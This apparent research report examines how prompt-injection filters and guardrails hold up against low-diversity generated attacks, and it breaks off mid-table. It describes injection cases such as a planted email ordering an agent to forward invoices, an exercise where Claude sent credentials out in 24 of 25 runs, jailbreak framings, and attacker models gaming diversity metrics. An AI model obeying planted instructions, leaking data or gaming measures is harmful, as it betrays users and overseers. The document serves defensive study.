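# How well LLM guardrails and prompt-injection filters withstand low-diversity machine-generated attacks

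## What do guardrails and prompt-injection filters do, and what are low-diversity attacks?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. Companies use these models to build chatbots, as well as agents, in which the model can call tools to read email, open web pages or run code. A guardrail checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful or hostile content. Many guardrails are classifiers, which are separate models that flag text that looks like an attack. This report calls all of these "filters", whether the maker sells them as guardrails or as prompt-injection detectors.

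Developers need example attacks to train a filter, and more to test it. They often produce these by filling in templates or asking a language model to write them. Both methods quickly produce thousands of texts, which can all use the same few ideas. How well a filter withstands such attacks, and how well that result predicts its performance against other attacks, depends first on what the filter does and where it runs in the system.

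### One email on its way through an agent

Filters exist because language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. This is risky in an agent, which keeps feeding the model new text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives the developer's and the user's prompts and writes a tool call, the software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, and the process repeats. Most security work treats the two prompts as trusted and the tool results as untrusted, because outsiders can write what the tools fetch.

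Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. A filter checks the user's prompt and finds nothing wrong. The model then calls the mail tool, which returns a delivery notice from a stranger. Most of the notice is harmless carrier text, but it also contains the payload, two sentences instructing the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address.

A filter on tool outputs checks the message before the model sees it. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes a typical arrangement. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, scores each new tool response separately. If the safety score falls below 0.5, the software replaces the entire response with a notice that the data was omitted; otherwise the response passes unchanged. If the mail tool returns ten messages in one response and one of them triggers the filter, the software removes all ten.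 In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the filter instead adds a warning and lets the text through, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). A false alarm then does less damage, but a real payload still reaches the model.

If the filter misses the payload and the model tries to forward the invoices, a check on the model's output can still stop it. In auto mode, a second classifier judges riskier actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the tool results, so the hostile email never reaches this classifier, which only has to detect that forwarding invoices isn't part of summarising mail. If the output is a written answer, an output guardrail like the one in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares it with the agent's intended function before the user receives it.

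### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The delivery notice is a prompt injection, which is text supplied as data or user input that makes a model override the instructions it should follow. It is *indirect* because the attacker planted it in material that the agent would read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. In a *direct* injection, the hostile text is in the user's own message.

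A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety training forbids. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. Some attacks are both, but they can also occur separately. A support bot that recommends a competitor after reading a planted instruction has suffered an injection, even though nothing it wrote was dangerous. Someone who coaxes forbidden content out of a bare model, with no application around it, has carried out a jailbreak without overriding anyone's instructions.

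The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters for filters because the two have different signs. Many jailbreaks ask for something recognisably harmful, while an injected request to forward invoices would be ordinary if it came from the user. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, a benchmark and detector for injections, suggest that confusing the two may cause some of the false alarms in existing detectors. Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines both attacks, but the classifier gives them a single label, "malicious".

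Some direct injections give a filter nothing to detect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step sending credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to catch. More varied training data would not obviously help here, and Anthropic's answer is to restrict what the agent can reach.

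### Three ways to build a filter

The simplest design is a small text classifier. A developer builds one by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards. It can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel. Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned models of 61 million to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. A text classifier needs no access to the model it protects, so it is easy to add to an existing product.

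Probes work on the protected model itself. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to research on what information a model's internal states hold. Probes are attractive as filters because they need little extra computation, since the model has to compute those numbers anyway. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a variant that appends a short instruction after the user's message, reads the resulting hidden state and then discards the instruction. Running a probe requires access to the model's internals, so outside customers of a closed model cannot build one.

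A developer can also use a full language model as a judge, with written criteria and room to reason, but this is slow. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) estimates that such a detector takes around a second per item, which adds up when an agent reads hundreds of tool outputs. A common layered design therefore uses a faster filter to screen everything and passes only what it flags to the judge. Anthropic's check on actions works this way, with a quick yes-or-no verdict first and reasoning only for flagged actions. On ordinary company traffic, the reasoning stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

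### Detection, false alarms and the base rate

That trade-off exists in every filter, because a filter normally produces a score and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks the filter flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can only raise these rates or leave them unchanged.

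Researchers often summarise a filter's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the filter scores a random attack above a random harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter can have a high AUC but catch few attacks at a low false-positive rate. For example, a filter that scores every attack above 95% of harmless texts and below the other 5% has an AUC of 0.95, yet it catches no attacks at any threshold with a false-positive rate under 5%. Jacob and colleagues found a milder version of this among real products, where the older detector with the best AUC caught fewer attacks than a rival when both were held to a 1% false-positive rate.

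Low false-positive rates matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, and a filter has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about one in twelve, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The next table gives this share for three values of *p*, with *d* fixed at 90%.

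| Share of inputs that are attacks | Real alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms at a 1% false-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real | Share that are real at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a given product. Kale and Vishwanath assume 1 in 100 when they estimate the cost of second checks. The bottom row is also plausible. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, roughly 1 in 100,000, though the pages an agent reads are not a random sample of the web. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list for language-model applications, even though Infosecurity Magazine's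 *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that recorded incidents are relatively few.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, since one task can involve many tool outputs. If a filter with a 1% false-positive rate checks 20 harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This is why Jacob and colleagues set thresholds for target false-positive rates between 1% and 0.05% instead of using the default threshold of 0.5. They later regretted choosing these thresholds using the test data, which a real operator would not have. Kale and Vishwanath offer the more practical rule of setting the threshold so that the filter flags 1% of an application's own normal tool outputs. This requires no attack examples, but measuring the resulting detection rate does, and the result depends on which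 attacks the tester picks.

### A thousand texts from five templates

A low-diversity set of attacks uses few techniques or templates, however many texts it contains. A technique is the way an attack is built to work on the model, whatever its wording or goal. For example, suppose a developer writes five templates, each with fixed wording and a slot for the attacker's request, and puts 200 different requests into each to produce a thousand attacks. Even if a language model then reworded every attack so that no two shared a sentence, the set would still contain at most five techniques.

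Published attack collections show similarly little variety. Damianakis and Psounis examined ASB, a benchmark for agents, and found that its 2,000 attack templates combine five wrappers with 400 tool names. They sort injection techniques into six broad classes, such as faking a trusted source or disguising the text, and ASB covers two. They reduced another source, TaskTracker, from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions by removing exact duplicates. For each model they studied, Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 agent runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Every attack in those runs uses one of six templates. That may be reasonable for studying how an agent behaves across many tasks, but six templates offer little variety for training a filter to recognize attacks.

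The effect of low diversity depends on where it occurs. If the **training set** contains attacks in only five wrappers, a filter can separate its training examples by recognising the wrappers, without learning what makes the enclosed requests hostile. It may then miss the same request in a sixth wrapper, or flag a harmless notice that resembles one of the five.

Low diversity in the **test set** makes the measured detection rate less reliable, though it doesn't change the filter itself. In the extreme case, a filter treats all texts from one template alike. A test of 1,000 attacks split evenly among five templates can then give only six results: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If the filter catches 90% of the techniques in circulation, 1,000 independent attacks would estimate that rate with a standard error of about one percentage point, while five templates would give a standard error of about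 13. Real filters are less uniform, so the true figure lies somewhere between, but treating every text as independent makes a test look more precise than it is.

A test can also hide the narrowness of the training data if it is narrow in the same way. To limit this, Jacob and colleagues used different source texts for the training and evaluation attacks, with ten linking phrases in training and eleven different ones in evaluation. But both sets use the same four ways of building an attack, so the evaluation is better evidence of performance on new wording than on new techniques.

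Real attackers' output can be narrow too. If attackers all ask similar models for attacks and get back the same few techniques, a filter could stop or miss nearly everything they send, depending on whether it detects those techniques. But attackers can also vary their methods. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest, people refined their attacks against a defended email assistant. Damianakis and Psounis labelled a sample of the entries and found that 69% of the templates disguised their text in some way, compared with 5% in the ready-made benchmarks.

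## Why do language models write attacks that resemble one another?

A developer who generates attacks often sends the same instruction to the same model thousands of times, whereas the people who entered LLMail-Inject had different habits and ideas. The model may already produce a few answers more often than others because of how its maker trained it. If the developer trains it further to write attacks that succeed, its answers can become even less varied.

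### One instruction, many times

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated calls rarely return identical text, but they often return the same idea in different words. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured the similarity of the answers by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so using several models may add less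 variety than a developer would hope.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. When they compared answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Their most persuasive evidence comes from a test that doesn't use embeddings. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 50 from each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The other 36 comparisons were much less common, and many appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors.

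Neither study looked at attacks, but a request for a prompt injection probably has a stock answer too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack-writing model at OpenAI that began its training by writing simple orders to ignore earlier instructions. The similarity comes only partly from the model, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of the answers.

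Templates limit variety more firmly, because filling their slots can never add a technique. Some developers combine tactics instead. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes WildTeaming, a framework that draws tactics from large public collections and mixes them at random. Twenty tactics would give 190 possible pairs, all made from the same twenty tactics.

### How fine-tuning narrows a model's output

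The models that developers use to write attacks have usually been trained in stages. A base model first learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Its maker then fine-tunes it on example answers and often trains it on raters' preferences, which makes the answers they liked more probable. One suspected cause of repetition is "typicality bias", which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as raters' tendency to prefer familiar text to novel text. Even a slight bias pushes the model toward familiar text over thousands of comparisons.

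Preference training is not always the main cause, however. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage and compared 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks. One version learned from reasoning examples written by two other models. This first stage removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, and preference training removed only another 4 points. A second version, which also learned from a broader mix of examples, lost 38% in the first stage and 23 points in preference training. Both kept little more than a third of the original variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that instead found that fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The two findings are compatible if the effect of the first stage depends on how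 varied its examples are, as Karouzos and colleagues argue.

The Olmo models lost variety in meaning while their wording stayed as varied or became more varied. In story writing, the reasoning version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Generated attacks with the same pattern would rarely repeat phrases but would use few techniques. Some of the lost variety is harmless, since training also removes wrong answers. But on a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers.

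Asking such a model to choose at random doesn't solve the problem. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuned models kept returning the same answer when asked for random draws, even though they could describe the intended distribution correctly. A developer who wants a random technique for each attack should pick it with ordinary code.

### What a success-only reward strengthens

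Some developers train a model specifically to attack. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes attacks, a judge scores the results, and training makes high-scoring attacks more probable. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attacks that the model wrote for the same goal. Suppose attack *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

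*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *η*)

where *r̄* is the group's average reward, *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *η* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. No term depends on whether the attack resembles the others.

In an example group of 16 attacks, six present the harmful request as fiction, two ask for a translation, and all eight of these succeed. The other eight use different techniques and fail. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Fiction receives a total push of +6 and translation only +2, although both worked every time. In a simple model with one adjustable score per technique, fiction's lead over translation then grows, and fiction gets the larger push again in the next group.

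Training reinforces a successful attack more strongly when success is rare. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9. If 15 succeed, each has an advantage of about 0.26, and if all 16 succeed, the group provides no training signal. When an attacker fails nearly every time at first, training therefore most strongly reinforces whichever attacks happen to work early on.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule for training that maximises average reward. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ is its reward minus the current average, then

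d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability, so the more common of two equally good outcomes increases its lead. The researchers conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is unavoidable under this objective, however well the model explores.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. In theory this solves the problem. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with a yes-or-no reward, the ideal model produces output *y* with probability proportional to *a*(*y*)e^(*v*(*y*)/*β*), where *a*(*y*) is the output's original probability, *v*(*y*) is its reward and *β* is the weight of the penalty. The probability of every successful output is multiplied by the same factor, so if fiction was three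 times as common as translation among successful outputs before training, that ratio stays the same.

Real models can't match this ideal exactly, and a weak penalty then favours narrow solutions. Dymetman gives a toy example with five outputs, three of them successful. One candidate stays close to the original mix of successes and succeeds 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output but succeeds 98% of the time, so it scores higher when the penalty is weak enough. Even a perfect penalty would only preserve the original model's mix, including any narrowness left by earlier fine-tuning.

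### Tava's three runs

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied an attacker rewarded only for success. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model. The attacker chose its own techniques. For each update, it wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and a classifier judged the defender's answers. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the defender to refuse the attacks that had worked while still answering harmless requests. Each of the three runs lasted 12 such rounds and included 36,864 training attacks.

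To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 separate AdvBench requests after every update. For each request *b*, the spread *d*_b is the average distance between the embeddings of its attacks. Attack Diversity Retention compares the spread after update *u* with the spread before training:

ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*_b(*u*) / Σ *d*_b(0)

A retention of 1 means the attacker has kept all of its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Before training, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for retention was below 0.75 and the attacks still worked. The tests of effectiveness included a rise of at least ten percentage points in first-attempt success. The table gives retention, its interval and the share of the 26 requests on which the first attack beat the original, untrained defender.

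| Check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1; 4% success | 1; 0% success | 1; 0% success |
| Round 4 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18); 42% | 0.84 (0.77–0.93); 4% | 0.79 (0.71–0.87); 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754); 92% | 0.77 (0.69–0.88); 38% | 0.79 (0.70–0.89); 58% |
| Round 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70); 85% | 0.61 (0.54–0.68); 58% | 0.63 (0.57–0.70); 77% |

All three runs met the criterion at round 12, but none did at rounds 4 or 8. Run 1 missed it at round 8 because the top of its interval was 0.004 too high. Retention did not decline steadily. In Run 1 it rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in Run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update. Later, retention in Run 1 rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Someone who measured only the first few updates could have concluded that training made the attacks more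 varied.

Tava's choice of when to stop also weakens the result. It stopped at round 12 partly to save money, after seeing that the intervals for all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are, so Tava calls them "nominal". All the runs used the same 26 requests, so their close agreement is weak evidence about other requests, and Tava never scored the 208 that the plan had set aside for a final test. In each run, though, spread fell for at least 22 of the 25 requests that had enough valid attacks to compare.

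Length explains some of the drop. Longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings, and by the end the average attack was 1.2 to 2.1 times its original length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final spread was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 times its starting value. All three intervals stayed below 1, which supports a fall in spread, but they extended slightly above 0.75, so the evidence for a fall of at least a quarter is weaker.

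The mix of techniques also changed. Tava's software assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven descriptions. Fiction and other hypothetical framings made up none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, but 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. Requests to present the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% to 16%. This would not be expected if training simply made the most successful early technique more common. Hypothetical framing may have worked more often once the attacker tried it, or the defender may have learned to refuse format requests. With only one training arrangement, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

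Runs with a similar loss of spread can also differ in which techniques they keep. Run 1 and Run 3 had almost the same retention, but at the last update hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in Run 1 and 32% in Run 3. In Run 3, invented backstories made up another 30%, and two other techniques had 17% or more each.

### Narrowing with a richer reward

Tava was reproducing a result from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose method, AdvGRPO, also trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker's reward gave credit for success, for harmful and detailed answers, and for attacks that kept to the goal, followed an assigned strategy and read fluently. Because none of these criteria rewarded variety, the attacker still settled on asking for help with a thriller or crime novel, much like the hypothetical framings in Tava's runs.

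Their most careful comparison also shows that attacks can come to resemble one another even when the defender isn't learning. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-14B for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, which did not change during training. The first copy's training did nothing to encourage variety. The second copy received a bonus for choosing tokens less predictably, and the third used a method that balances the updates to keep this unpredictability steady.

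The bonus raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34, but cut the attack success rate from 84% to 73%. It replaced some of the novels with screenplays, documentaries and training courses, all variations on the same harmless pretext. The balancing method maintained the success rate, but the attacks still used novels as the pretext. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that both methods work at the wrong level. Making token choices more random changes how an attack is worded, but the reward still gives the model no reason to look for another strategy.

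### One defender or many

OpenAI ran into the same problem while developing GPT-Red, which it trained mainly to write prompt injections. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up producing only a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was also learning. Attackers that trained alone were also more prone to this collapse and did worse against defenders they had not trained against.

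Wallace and colleagues responded by training the attacker against many defenders, including models that resisted different kinds of attack. Repeating a single attack then earns less reward, because some defenders will block it. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tested the attacks that had beaten each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender's weaknesses.

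This supports the remedy but doesn't show how much it increases variety. Attacks tailored to nine defenders could still amount to one technique per defender. The team read the finished model's attacks and judged them highly diverse, but did not publish measurements comparing the variety of attacks with one defender and with many.

A filter can also reduce the variety of attacks that succeed. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used up to 100 independent search programs to find injections against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Without a filter, the programs found four types of attack, grouped by what the agent did, such as writing a file or revealing a secret. About 20 programs were enough to find all four types, and adding more produced only further examples. When the team added a filter that checked for suspicious patterns, every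 successful attack made the agent write a file, because the filter blocked the other types. Results varied greatly with the random seed, so the exact counts mean little. But the mechanism is simple and implies that attacks collected against one filter partly reflect that filter's gaps.

### Is narrowing inevitable?

Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much of a model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their original variety. Those models trained on tasks such as mathematics and code, so the figure may not hold for attacks. On one set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning after the usual fine-tuning removed 37% of the base model's variety in a single stage, so the loss evidently depends on both the starting model and the task.

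Changing the reward can also remove the advantage that common outcomes have. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that produced the same outcome. In the earlier example, each fictional attack would get 1 ÷ (6/16), or about 2.7, and each translation 1 ÷ (2/16), or 8. After subtracting the new average of 2, the two translations together get three times as much push as the six fictional attacks together, which reverses the original imbalance. In a small artificial task with several equally good solutions, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version found them all. Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on reasoning problems and molecule design, but not on attacks.

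The evidence therefore points to the reward as the main cause, with training against a single defender making the problem worse. This isn't proven, because Tava tested only one reward with one defender, and OpenAI changed the defenders without reporting how varied the attacks were in each setup. A direct test would train the same attacker under both kinds of reward, against one defender and against many.

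Such a test would need a way to decide when two attacks count as the same outcome. If the software treats every new wording as a different outcome, all 16 attacks in a group look equally rare, and dividing by their frequency changes nothing. Sorting the attacks by technique would avoid this, provided the attacker can't fool whatever does the sorting.

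## How can the variety of a set of attacks be measured?

Two attacks can differ in their words, their meanings or their techniques. Researchers can measure each of these, but the results often conflict. For example, a thousand attacks from one template may have few words in common if each is placed in a different email. Calling a dataset diverse therefore means little without saying which measure was used.

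### Overlap of wording

The cheapest measures split each text into overlapping runs of *n* words, called n-grams. If *A* and *B* are the sets of n-grams in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two texts together. "The parcel will arrive on Monday morning" and "The parcel will arrive on Tuesday morning" each contain four 4-grams. Two of these appear in both sentences, so the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Changing one word out of seven was enough to bring it down from 1.

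Developers often find near-duplicates by scoring how similar texts are, linking every pair that scores above some threshold, and treating each linked group as a single example. No standard threshold exists, so *Intent Laundering* (2026), a study of safety datasets, tried values from 0.7 to 0.99 and compared the datasets with a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the harmful requests in AdvBench were near-identical, and the safety datasets contained far more duplication than the mathematics problems.

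Many near-duplicates are good evidence that a set of attacks is repetitive, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the set is varied. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained nokast-secureRAG, a small filter that checks documents retrieved to help a model answer a question. One language model wrote 5,233 pairs of questions and documents, some containing attacks, and a second model checked the labels. Rai compared each of the 311 malicious test documents with the most similar training document of the same attack type. The average 4-gram similarity was only 0.06 and the highest was 0.39, so no pair reached the near-duplicate threshold of 0.5. Almost 80% of the 4-grams in the malicious test documents never appeared in the malicious training documents.

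The most similar pair nevertheless used the same attack template, once in the abstract of a research paper and once in a list of symptoms. Rai explains that the generator drew its payloads from a limited range of techniques and varied the carrier text around them. Carrier text can hide this repetition. If two 200-word documents have only a 23-word payload in common, they share 20 of their 374 distinct 4-grams, which gives a similarity of 0.05, close to the average in Rai's data.

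The filter caught 99.4% of the test attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, but these results don't show how it would handle unfamiliar templates. A list of fixed text patterns caught 68.8% of the same attacks, so about two thirds of them probably contained phrases that someone could have listed in advance. Rai takes the attacks the list missed as evidence that the test was not trivial. Comparing the payloads without their carrier text would have given a more useful measure of variety.

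Word matching misses almost all overlap once a text has been translated. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its guardrail model's training data overlapped with 27.1% of the items in a Russian test set of prompt injections, but with only 0.07% of those in an English test set translated from the same source.

### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings can reveal a paraphrase that shares no n-grams with the original. The usual summary is the average cosine distance between all pairs of attacks:

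*d̄* = (2 / *n*(*n* − 1)) Σ_(*i*<*j*) (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ))

Here *n* is the number of attacks and *e*ᵢ is the embedding of attack *i*. Tava's retention measure tracked an average of this kind during training.

The average distance between pairs of attacks may not show how the attacks are grouped. Suppose one set contains two unrelated attacks and an exact copy of each, while another contains four different attacks with a similarity of 1/3 between every pair. The average distance is 0.67 in both sets, even though the first has only two distinct attacks.

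The Vendi score separates these cases. It starts from a matrix *K* of the similarities between every pair of attacks, including each attack's similarity of 1 with itself. The eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ of *K*/*n* add up to 1 and show how the set spreads over independent directions. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

and ranges from 1, when all the attacks are identical, to *n*, when no two are similar at all. It gives 2 for the set with copies and about 3.5 for the other, so it works as an effective number of distinct attacks. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), a paper on text generation, also computes the score from n-gram overlap, with the same weakness for reworded text.

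Evidence from other kinds of writing supports the Vendi score. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the score agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time about the variety of idea proposals, more often than the other automatic measures did. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that five embedding models ranked ways of generating ideas in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. Neither result shows that the score can distinguish attack techniques.

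A high similarity between two texts doesn't prove they are duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for benchmark problems with equivalents in training data. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates in meaning.

The larger problem is that embeddings depend strongly on topic. Two attacks from one template may have very different embeddings if one asks for invoices and the other for holiday photographs. Some researchers therefore measure style separately. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, Beutel and colleagues (2024) report a variety score of 0.21 for one method's prompt injections overall and 0.56 for their style. They also printed some of the attacks for readers to judge, because they found variety hard to measure.

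### Rewarding an attacker for variety

These weaknesses become more serious when a developer trains an attacker to score well on a measure. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. When rewarded only for success, RL-Hammer settled on one pattern. The researchers then trained versions that were also rewarded for low similarity between attacks. The table shows how similar each version's attacks were by three measures. BLEU measures n-gram overlap, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Lower scores mean more apparent variety.

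| Measure used in the added reward | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each version did well on the measure that its training rewarded, with almost no loss of success. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy repeated. The version rewarded for low BLEU scores changed capital letters and wording. The version rewarded for distant embeddings put an irrelevant question before its usual instruction, which moved the embedding without changing the attack.

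Checking with a second measure helps only sometimes. For the attacker trained on BLEU, embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72, which would have shown that its attacks were becoming more alike. But the attacker trained on embeddings also got a near-perfect score from the judge, so using the judge as an independent check would not have revealed that the attacker was gaming the measure. With any automatic measure of variety, a person also needs to read a sample of the attacks, especially if the attacker was trained to optimise that measure.

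### Counting techniques

Technique coverage is the share of techniques on a fixed list that appear at least once in a set of attacks. Changing an attack's capitalisation or adding an irrelevant question does not increase coverage, provided that whoever labels the attacks recognises the underlying technique. Developers can also act on the result easily, because they can see which techniques are missing.

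Coverage does not show how evenly a set uses its techniques. Suppose 100 attacks use four techniques, with 70 attacks using the first, 20 the second, and 5 each of the other two. Against a list of just those four, coverage is 100%, the same as for a set with 25 attacks of each. Shannon entropy takes the proportions into account. If *p*ₖ is the share of attacks that use technique *k*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.87

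and e^0.87 is about 2.4. The set is as varied, by this measure, as one that uses 2.4 techniques equally. The Vendi score would also be 2.4 if attacks with the same technique had identical embeddings and attacks with different techniques had completely unrelated ones.

Another option is the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ *p*ₖ². It is the chance that two attacks drawn at random use different techniques, which is 0.465 here and 0.75 for the even set. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that searches agents for injection vulnerabilities, reports this index together with entropy divided by its maximum. The index depends mainly on the most common techniques, while entropy responds more to rare ones.

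All of these calculations require a list of techniques and a consistent way to label attacks. They become more complicated when one attack uses several techniques, as many real attacks do.

### PIAtlas: a list of injection techniques

Damianakis and Psounis published such a list, PIAtlas, in October 2026. They held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They identified six parts and made each one a class. The classes contain 34 techniques, which divide into 131 sub-techniques. The table shows how often each class appeared in 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and in 4,000 templates from the LLMail-Inject contest. The columns add up to more than 100% because one template can belong to several classes.

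| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | LLMail-Inject templates |
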